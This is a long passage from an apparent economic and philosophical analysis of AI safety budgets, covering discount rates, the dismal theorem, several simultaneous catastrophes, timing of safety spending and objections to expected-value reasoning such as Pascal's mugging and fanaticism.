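This means a pause would do a lot of harm if the optimists are right about medicine. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If AI would halve that rate, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.45% of the population. Most of them would be old. If they had 14.5 years left on average, as Covid's victims did, the loss would equal that from a 0.16-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction, since extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower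 the extinction risk by more than 0.16 points, even before counting lost growth.

Funding alignment research doesn't have to cause such a delay, but many other safety measures would. Lashkari points out that most of the measures Bengio and colleagues proposed would also affect how fast AI develops. Their full cost would include the delay as well as the money budgeted for them.

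## Discount rates, extreme losses and the timing of spending

Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year, while Shulman and Thornley use 7%. Economists usually derive or criticize such rates with the Ramsey rule.

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a government takes $1 from people today, invests it, and pays it back with interest at rate *r* after *t* years. The investment just breaks even if the satisfaction people lose today equals the satisfaction they gain later:

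*u*′(*c*₀) = e^(−*ρt*) × e^(*rt*) × *u*′(*c*ₜ).

Here *u*′(*c*) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes *c*, and *ρ* is pure time preference, the rate at which people favor the present just because it comes sooner. An extra dollar matters less to richer people. A common assumption is that its value falls in proportion to *c*^(−*η*), where *η* measures the curvature of utility. If *η* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if *η* is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. When consumption grows at rate *g*, the equation simplifies to

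*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

With time preference of 1%, growth of 2% and *η* equal to 1, the discount rate is 3%. In its 2003 Circular A-4, which is back in force, the White House tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. The 7% is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. The 2023 revision had replaced both with 2%.

| Discount rate | $10 million life saved in 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
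|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.2 million | $3.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 3% | $7.4 million | $2.3 million | $520,000 |
| 7% | $5.1 million | $340,000 | $12,000 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% raises the value of a life by about 60% for a danger ten years away. Shulman and Thornley's benefit of $646 billion would become about $1.04 trillion, turning a thin margin into a comfortable one. For a danger a century away, the same change multiplies the value by 120. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, points out that at a 5% rate, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

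The table keeps the value of a life at $10 million for a century, which is a common mistake. The rule includes *ηg* because future people will be richer, so an extra dollar will be worth less to them. But richer people also pay more for safety, roughly in proportion to their income. If incomes grow by 2% a year, a life saved in 100 years is worth about $3.8 million today at a 3% discount rate, seven times the figure in the table. When *η* is 1, the two effects of growth cancel, and lives are discounted only for pure time preference. The UK Treasury follows this logic and discounts health and lives at 1.5%, though its standard rate has long been 3.5%.

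### Discounting for catastrophe

One reason to give the future less weight is that humanity may go extinct. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, rejected every other reason for pure time preference. It set *ρ* at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of extinction, a figure it assumed rather than estimated. That rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century and a 1% chance over ten years, which is the same as Jones's baseline.

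The UK Treasury's 3.5% discount rate includes 1% for what it calls catastrophic risk. The Treasury uses this term for much more than extinction, including wars and new technologies that make a project obsolete, so the 1% is no evidence about existential risk. If it were an annual chance of human extinction, the probability of extinction within a century would be 63%.

These allowances work for a road or a sea wall, which has no effect on the chance of extinction, but not for a program meant to lower that chance, because the program changes the discount rate used to judge it. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and every year of civilization counts equally. The expected future is then 1,000 years long, and a program that permanently halves the risk extends it to 2,000 years.

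An analyst who keeps discounting at 0.1% finds only half of the true gain, because that rate still includes the risk that the program removed. Each year the program has a 0.05% chance of averting an extinction, which would save 1,000 expected years, so it gains half an expected year annually. Discounted at 0.1% and summed over all future years, these gains total 500 years.

The error shrinks to less than 5% if the analyst also discounts the future by 1% a year for other reasons, so it matters mainly to people who give distant generations nearly full weight. It is easy to avoid by separating survival from the discount rate. In the Australian Treasury lecture, the formula for social welfare has a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, and the program changes only that term. Jones's model also keeps survival and discounting separate. Using Stern's 0.1% discount rate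 in such a model would count the risk of extinction twice.

### The dismal theorem

Some economists think the severity of the worst possible outcomes matters more than the choice of discount rate. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about extreme losses can outweigh discounting, a result known as the dismal theorem.

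It starts by adding uncertainty to the Ramsey rule. If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve with mean *g* and a known standard deviation *s*, the discount rate becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg* − ½*η*²*s*².

Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people want to save more when the future might be poor. But people have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations, which include few disasters. Allowing for every possible value of *s* means averaging many bell curves, some of them very wide. With the standard statistical assumptions, the result is a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail.

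The probability of a collapse in consumption then shrinks slowly as the collapse gets deeper, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises fast. Suppose *η* is 2 and the probability falls with the 30th power of the size of the collapse, measured on a logarithmic scale. Each further 63% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 7.4 times as valuable. Between the tenth such fall and the eleventh, the probability drops by 94%, so the deeper collapse adds less to the expected value of an extra dollar. Between the twentieth and the twenty-first, it drops by only 77%, so the deeper collapse adds more. The additions keep growing from there, which makes the expected value of an extra dollar in the future infinite. More data moves the point where the additions start to grow to deeper collapses, but never removes it. Taken literally, this result means people today should give up almost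 everything they have to provide for that future.

In this example, the turning point comes after about 15 falls, when consumption is one three-millionth of its present level, or less than 2 cents a year for an average American. The infinity comes entirely from comparing levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, criticized the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with any chance of hitting, even one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as people put a finite value on reducing their own risk of death.

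The theorem also requires the tail to be fat relative to people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The largest falls followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if *η* is at least 4, which is higher than most estimates. This is decent evidence about wars and depressions but weak evidence about AI, because every country in the data survived and most could trade with countries that were doing better.

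Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem leaves out policy, applies fully to AI. The theorem concerns how bad the future might be, but a budget depends on how much of the danger spending can remove. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would not affect what to buy.

Robert Pindyck made the related point, in a 2011 symposium on the theorem, that if there is a limit to how valuable an extra dollar can become, the expected value is finite however fat the tail is. A thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it is more likely to reach the limit. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

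Weitzman himself had proposed a limit in 2009, modeled on the value of a statistical life (VSL) but applied to civilization as a whole. For AI, the limit is easy to calculate if only living people count. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. That is the largest possible loss in this calculation, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $3.4 billion. The exact shape of the tail no longer matters, only the probability of reaching its end. The theorem then gives no reason to spend more than an ordinary calculation with the same probability would justify.

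One reason to keep unlikely outcomes in the calculation is that a simulation of AI's effects that leaves out every outcome with less than a 1% chance could miss up to $34 trillion of expected loss. If the limit on losses includes future generations, it could be thousands of times higher, and the budget would depend mostly on how long humanity is likely to last.

### Several catastrophes at once

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes cannot judge the projects to avert them one at a time. In their model, a catastrophe permanently cuts consumption by some fraction, and averting it costs a permanent share of consumption. Each project that goes ahead makes people poorer today, so paying for the next one hurts more, and also makes the future richer, so the next one is less urgent.

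When *η* is 2, their rule is fairly simple. Let *w* be the share of consumption that people would give up to remove one risk if they did nothing about the others, and let *τ* be the share it actually costs. A set of projects has the same effect on welfare as multiplying consumption by

(1 + the sum of *w*/(1 − *w*)) × the product of (1 − *τ*),

where the sum and the product run over all the projects in the set. Take three invented projects. Removing the risk of pandemics is worth 10% of consumption and costs 2%, removing AI risk is worth 20% and costs 15%, and removing the risk of nuclear war is worth 20% and costs 18%.

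| Risks removed | Net gain, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| Pandemics | 8.9% |
| AI | 6.3% |
| Nuclear war | 2.5% |
| Pandemics and nuclear war | 9.4% |
| Pandemics and AI | 13.4% |
| All three | 10.0% |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but the best choice is to address pandemics and AI but not nuclear war. If every benefit and cost were a hundredth as large, all three projects would be worth doing together. Judging projects separately is therefore a serious problem for budgets on the scale of Jones's 15.8% of GDP, or the 12% of consumption that Growiec and Prettner found people would pay. A government deciding whether to spend 0.1% of GDP can safely judge AI separately.

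Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors who are poorer. When the catastrophes are extinctions, projects to prevent them can instead make one another more valuable, because preventing one extinction achieves little if another soon follows. Suppose that in every future century the risk of extinction is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 1% from everything else. Humanity can then expect about 6 more centuries. Permanently ending the pandemic risk would add 2 centuries. If the AI risk were already gone, ending the pandemic risk would add 75.

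Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, used this effect to criticize a well-known biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In the most favorable of their three models, spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1% would save a year of life for 13 cents to $5. That model assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. With a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50 to $200. If the spending lowers the risk for only one century, it rises to $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

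### How long a future there is to protect

High risk is usually an argument for spending more on safety. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that for people who care about the distant future it can be the reverse. Suppose each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the expected future is worth only 4 centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. If an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and doesn't affect the risk in later centuries, its value is *f* × *v* at any level of risk, where *v* is the value of one century of human life. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. The two are equal because the first cut reduces the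 probability of extinction by ten times as much, but the expected future it protects is about a tenth as long.

Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and a full century when it is 1%. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, reducing risk is worth more overall, and the difference between low and high starting risks is larger. For example, if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%.

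The standard reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, dangerous technology has arrived before the ability to manage it, but the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad works out what this would imply for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% a century during the perils.

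| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the period of high risk is short and the world afterwards is extremely safe. Thorstad doubts both. He argues that growing wisdom is too vague a mechanism to explain such a large fall in risk. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century, and a hostile AI could probably reach Mars.

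However, Thorstad sets aside the most relevant argument here, that AI itself could end the perils. Much of the danger from AI may be concentrated in the period when developers first build systems more capable than people. If those systems are safe, they might help to manage other risks, but they might also make weapons easier to invent. The evidence for a lasting fall in risk is too weak to justify a safety budget based mainly on the trillions of lives that might follow.

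A continuing extinction risk barely weakens the case based on people alive today. At 20% a century, it takes fewer than 2 years, on average, from someone with 40 years left to live. Thorstad accepts that some safety work may be worth its cost for the present generation alone. Shulman and Thornley's calculation and Jones's baseline are both based on people alive today.

### Whether faster growth is safer

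If the world is in a dangerous period, getting through it faster might make us safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up for as long as the world has it. Transition risk comes from developing a new technology.

If state risk is the only risk, faster progress through the same series of technologies cannot raise the total risk, because it shortens the time spent at each stage. Stopping is the worst choice, since any constant yearly risk eventually makes extinction certain.

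Progress helps only if later stages are eventually safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they sacrifice more for safety. Risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Humanity can survive indefinitely in their model only if *η* is above 1. In their illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

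The result assumes that governments choose the best safety policy at every moment. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, so each country leaves it to others to provide. The record on pandemics is also evidence against the assumption, because US grants for emergency preparedness shrank while the country grew richer.

The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. The worry about AI is roughly that dangerous technology will accelerate while safety measures improve at their own pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, in this case, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

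Much of the danger from AI is transition risk, which faster development could raise or lower. Suppose the yearly risk rises with the speed of development raised to some power. Doubling the speed halves the development time, so the total risk stays the same if the power is 1 and doubles if it is 2. Good policy can offset some of the added risk, but nobody has measured the power for AI.

A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that slowing technology usually makes catastrophe more likely. But 2PM also quotes the paper's caveat that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favor well-targeted safety measures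 that do little to slow general progress. Funding for alignment research fits that description much better than a halt to all technology does.

### Spending now or later

A funder who waits a year can earn interest, and may also find that each dollar of research achieves more. The danger is that the chance to prevent the catastrophe passes in the meantime. If *i* is the interest rate, *q* is the yearly improvement in what a dollar achieves, and *h* is the chance that the opportunity passes within the year, waiting is better when

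(1 + *i*)(1 + *q*)(1 − *h*) > 1.

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the opportunity has a 10% chance of passing each year, so it lasts ten years on average. Waiting is then worthwhile only if research gets at least 6% more productive every year. That is quite possible, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that recent AI models have already made safety researchers much more productive. But the best projects available now may be much better than the average, and later researchers build on earlier findings. Both are reasons to fund the best work now and keep some money for later.

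*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the distinction between transition risk and state risk to the timing of research inside an AI company. Slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, so it leaves transition risk unchanged and adds state risk from models already in use. A pause stops transition risk for as long as the pause lasts. Either kind of delay is worthwhile only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

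Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything. To keep the monthly risk close to 1%, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company uses all its compute for this research, so the work takes about 17 months. If a rival's progress limits the delay to a year, the company has only 30 months in total. The plan then fails if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

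Companies can do much of this work first with only a modest loss of value, because their compute keeps growing while they wait. In the scenario it quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If research is only just productive enough for this approach to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces risk. But the case for early research doesn't depend on the exact figures. As long as the findings carry over to stronger models, early research protects against every later model, including those a company would already have built if it had left the research until later.

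## Objections to acting on expected value when probabilities are small

The calculations so far weight every outcome by its probability, however small. Critics object that following this rule leads to absurd choices when the stakes are enormous and the chance of affecting them is tiny. The objection may succeed against some arguments for AI safety spending but not others, because a 1% risk to a whole country is very different from a one-in-a-billion chance that a donation prevents extinction.

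### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day of life to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is

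(1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could refuse if the probability of the mugger keeping a promise fell at least as fast as the promise grew. This happens early in the story, when Pascal sees a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the money, but a much smaller chance of getting back 2,000 times the money. The mugger gets around this by asking how likely it is that the magic is real and can deliver any amount promised. Once Pascal names a probability, however small, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it.

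*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the mugging to a pub, where a stranger asks for a beer. The stranger makes plausible claims, without invoking magic, about how everyday actions could, with a minute probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

The mugger exploits fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines this as the view that, for any finite benefit and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite benefit that would be better to have with that probability, and otherwise nothing, than the original benefit for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sees no upper limit to value has to accept this.

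### A chain of good trades

Acting on expected value looks foolish in the mugging, but the alternatives have strange results too. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of trades. Someone about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

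| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent by itself, but someone who makes all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

One response is to accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It is nearly the same as fanaticism. Another is to refuse a trade somewhere along the chain, which they call timidity. A timid person thinks that at some point no increase in the prize, even a trillionfold one, can make up for a 0.1% fall in the probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B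 and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Suppose a big enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability of winning. Then we can start with a certain prize and build a series of gambles, each less likely to pay off but better than the one before, until the probability is as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain prize. We must therefore accept that conclusion, deny that a big enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability, or reject transitivity.

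Recklessness also causes trouble with lotteries that have no largest prize. Suppose a ticket gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one unit to the ticket's expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximizes expected value would then trade any prize they won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem affects reckless rules in general, including those that don't use expected value.

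### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. Suppose someone would give up saving one person for certain to get a one-in-a-million chance of saving a large enough number of people, but wouldn't give up saving 2,500 people for certain to get the same chance of saving any number. They would then refuse the trade they had accepted if all the lives in it were multiplied by 2,500, although the odds and proportions would be the same.

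If someone refuses to give up even the smallest certain benefit for a one-in-a-million chance of a larger one, however large, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower probability is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These experiments are good evidence against ignoring a 1% risk, but much weaker evidence against ignoring one chance in 10 quadrillion, where distrust of the mugger seems sensible.

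### Ignoring small probabilities

A donor can spend $10 million on either malaria nets or AI safety research. The nets would save 2,500 people for certain, at $4,000 each. The research would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and saving 8 billion people, assuming the same rate as in the earlier example, where $10 billion lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The research has the higher expected value, at 8,000 lives saved.

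The simplest alternative is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With that threshold, the donor should buy nets. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about one in 2 quadrillion, which would rule out paying the mugger but still favor funding research over buying nets.

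Nicholas Smith also defends thresholds. He argues that people can't measure probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below one in 10,000, they may also ignore those below two in 10,000, then three, and eventually all probabilities.

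A threshold also makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years is about a one in 9 million chance per hour. Anyone who applied Buffon's threshold hour by hour would ignore the whole risk.

Everyday precautions raise a similar problem. An American's chance of dying in a car crash is around 0.1% a decade. Spread over 10,000 trips, that is one in 10 million per trip, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each trip would never wear a seatbelt. Kokotajlo (2018) points out in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for the usual long-term projects without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Pruss (2022) suggests applying the threshold to whole policies instead of single choices, since small chances add up when repeated often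 enough.

People who ignore probabilities below a threshold can pay to restrict their own future choices. Suppose a charity has a 1.5-in-10,000 chance of receiving the means to save 1,000 people. If it receives them, it can exchange those means for a coin toss that saves either a million people or no one. At that point the coin toss looks far better. In advance, though, the chance of receiving the means and then winning the toss is only 0.75 in 10,000. This is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the plan looks worthless. The charity would therefore pay today to stop itself from making an exchange that it would later want to make.

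Beckstead and Thomas describe a more defensible version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, so dividing an outcome into hours makes no difference. At Buffon's threshold, it ignores the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%. If it ranks states of the world, a 1% risk of extinction extends well beyond the worst 0.01%, so reducing that risk to 0.9999% still counts, and the donor should fund the research after all.

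Under tail discounting, saving one person with a probability just above the threshold can still be better than saving 10^80 people with a probability just below it. But tail discounting does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that even longtermism holds when people ignore very small probabilities.

### Limits on value and aversion to risk

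Another way to stop the mugger is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose the value of saving *n* people is

*n*/(*n* + *K*),

which rises toward 1 but never reaches it. *K* is the number of people at which value reaches half its maximum. If *K* is 1 billion, the nets win by nearly three to one. If *K* is 10 billion, the research wins by almost two to one. The switch comes at about 3.6 billion, and nothing in the rule tells the donor which figure to use.

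A ceiling on total value can also make distant events matter too much. If the universe already contains enormous numbers of happy people, the total may be so near its maximum that saving anyone on Earth adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, since helping people in extreme poverty doesn't become trivial just because life went well in another galaxy long ago. They also doubt there is any limit to how bad suffering can be.

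Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility changes the probabilities instead. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where *p* is the probability of the better one. For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) might be *p*². The donor's one-in-a-million chance then gets a weight of one in a trillion, which makes the research worth 0.008 lives against 2,500 for the nets.

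The result reverses if the donor applies the same formula to the state of the world. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 99.0001% increases the weight on survival by about two in a million. The research is then worth nearly 16,000 lives, twice its expected value, because extinction is now the worst outcome and a cautious person gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome.

Risk weighting doesn't eliminate fanaticism either. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and value is measured in lives saved, the donor would choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 2.5 quadrillion people over saving 2,500 for certain. That is far more people than are alive today, but a project that protected a vast future population might save that many.

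Richard Pettigrew argues that caution may count against preventing extinction, because some possible futures are worse than extinction. Suppose extinction has a value of zero. If humanity survives, it has a 2% chance of an excellent future worth 1,000, a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −1,000, and otherwise an ordinary future worth 1. The expected value of survival is about 11. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², the weight on the terrible future rises from 1% to 1.99%, and the weight on the excellent one falls from 2% to 0.04%. Survival is then worth about −18.5, and removing a 1% risk of extinction makes the overall prospect slightly worse.

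Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out an argument for using such cautious weights. According to this argument, when we choose for other people, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it and otherwise be cautious. We can't ask future people about theirs, so decisions that mainly affect them should be cautious.

The result depends on terrible futures being bad enough and likely enough, and there is little evidence on either. It also leaves out people alive now, most of whom want to go on living, and a government that wants to protect its citizens has no reason to ignore their deaths.

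### Dominance and the worst case

Christian Tarsney relies on a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. If we consider only the donor's two options, neither dominates, because the nets are more likely to save at least 2,500 people and the research is more likely to save billions. The donor may therefore choose either under this principle.

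The answer can change once the donor includes uncertainty about everything else of value in the universe, such as life on other planets. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, and half of the probability lies within 2.5 billion lives of the center. The nets always add 2,500 lives, which lifts the total past the center only if it was already less than 2,500 lives below it. The chance of that is about 0.32 in a million. The research raises the chance of passing the center by about 0.40 in a million, because 8 billion lives would lift the total from much further below. The research also raises the chance of passing every other level by more than the nets do, so it dominates.

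According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that reasonable people are uncertain enough for this to apply to many gambles with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. That would support the donor's research without requiring anyone to accept the mugger's offer.

The drawback is that the donor's choice then depends on events the donor can't affect. Wilkinson shows how odd this is with an example in which the uncertainty is about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism might have to prefer the risky option today, while knowing that they would stop preferring it once archaeologists had learned enough about the valley, whatever the archaeologists found.

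Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends it for some regulations, when nobody can put a probability on a catastrophic outcome and eliminating the danger would not cost too much. Maximin favors the nets if we count lives saved, since the research may save no one. But it gives almost no guidance if we compare states of the world, because extinction remains possible either way.

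Maximin compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, which is a serious weakness for setting an AI safety budget. It would justify paying almost any price for a program that could remove the whole risk, even if the risk were one in a trillion. But it would give no value to a program that cut the risk from 10% to 1%, because the worst possible outcome would stay the same.

### Noisy estimates

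Some critics accept expected value but doubt the numbers people put into it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument about donations in 2011. He reasoned that a surprisingly high estimate is more likely than an ordinary one to contain a large error, so a donor should move it toward what they expected before seeing it.

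This starting expectation is called a prior. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, then

adjusted estimate = prior + (estimate − prior) × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *e* is that of the error. Suppose programs typically produce $1 of benefit per dollar, with a standard deviation of $1. An analyst estimates that one program produces $100, with an error of $10. The estimate gets a weight of 1/101, and the adjusted figure is $1.98.

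Larger estimates of value usually have larger errors. If the error is always as large as the estimate, the largest estimates become the smallest after adjusting for error.

| Estimated benefit per dollar | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $1.20 |
| $10 | $10 | $1.09 |
| $100 | $100 | $1.01 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $1.001 |

The size of the adjustment depends heavily on the shape of the prior. The prior in the table makes a true return of $100 practically impossible. If returns instead commonly differ by factors of ten, and the estimate may also be wrong by a factor of ten, an estimate of $1,000 shrinks only to about $32. So the adjustment is a strong reason to distrust a single uncertain calculation, but it can't rule out that some programs are far better than average.

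Choosing among many options adds another error, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten programs each truly return $1 per dollar, and each estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 50 cents. The highest of the ten estimates will average $1.77. With 100 programs, it will average $2.25. A funder who picks the program with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to return less than estimated, even if every analyst was unbiased.

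These corrections matter most when the estimated benefits only narrowly exceed the costs. On the most cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even at about 60% of the risk reduction they assume, so moderate shrinkage of that estimate could push the benefits below the costs.

### When the far future dominates

Estimates of effects on the distant future rest on even less data. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021) gives three reasons why these effects will rarely outweigh short-term ones.

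One objection is that the probability of an effect may fall faster than its size grows. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of affecting more than 50 lives is less than one in a million. Astronomical effects are then possible but add almost nothing to the expected value. Historical evidence suggests that even huge shocks often fade; Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their prewar populations by the mid-1950s.

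Good and bad effects may also cancel out, because when we know very little about an action's long-term effects, we have no strong reason to expect more good than harm. Finally, people can choose only among options they have thought of. Even if some cheap action would improve the next million years, a donor who has no way to find it can't fund it.

Thorstad thinks none of the three limits applies to asteroid detection, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict impacts, and Congress knew what it could fund. A US survey found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across for $70 million. Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, assuming a one-in-6,000 chance of an impact each century, a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected one would cause extinction, and 10^13 future lives.

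However, those inputs give about $42,000. The $7 figure appears to leave out the one-in-6,000 chance of an impact. Malaria nets would then save lives more cheaply, unless the future population is more than about ten times larger than assumed. Thorstad cites estimates of up to 10^55, so the survey may still save more lives per dollar, but only if we rely on a number that nobody can check.

Some of these limits don't apply to AI safety. Human extinction would certainly be permanent, and there are known projects to fund. But there is no science of AI catastrophes comparable to astronomy, and safety research can do harm if it also makes AI more capable. That risk is a good reason to distrust claims about trillions of future lives that rest on one researcher's guess about a particular project.

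### Many small gifts

Most of these objections hardly matter for a government. A 1% risk of catastrophe is 100 times Buffon's threshold, and a program that lowers it to 0.9% has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which is ten times the threshold. The government would face a difficulty only if it judged each small grant separately.

Donors face that problem directly. In the earlier example, a gift of $10,000 bought a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Suppose a million people are considering such a gift, and each gift would add the same amount to the chance of success.

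| People who give $10,000 | Chance that their gifts prevent extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If everyone applies Buffon's threshold to their own gift, nobody gives. Together they pass up a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, or 8 million lives in expectation. A summary of Kosonen's paper describes a similar asteroid-defense case, in which each effort has a negligible chance of making a difference but the efforts succeed together.

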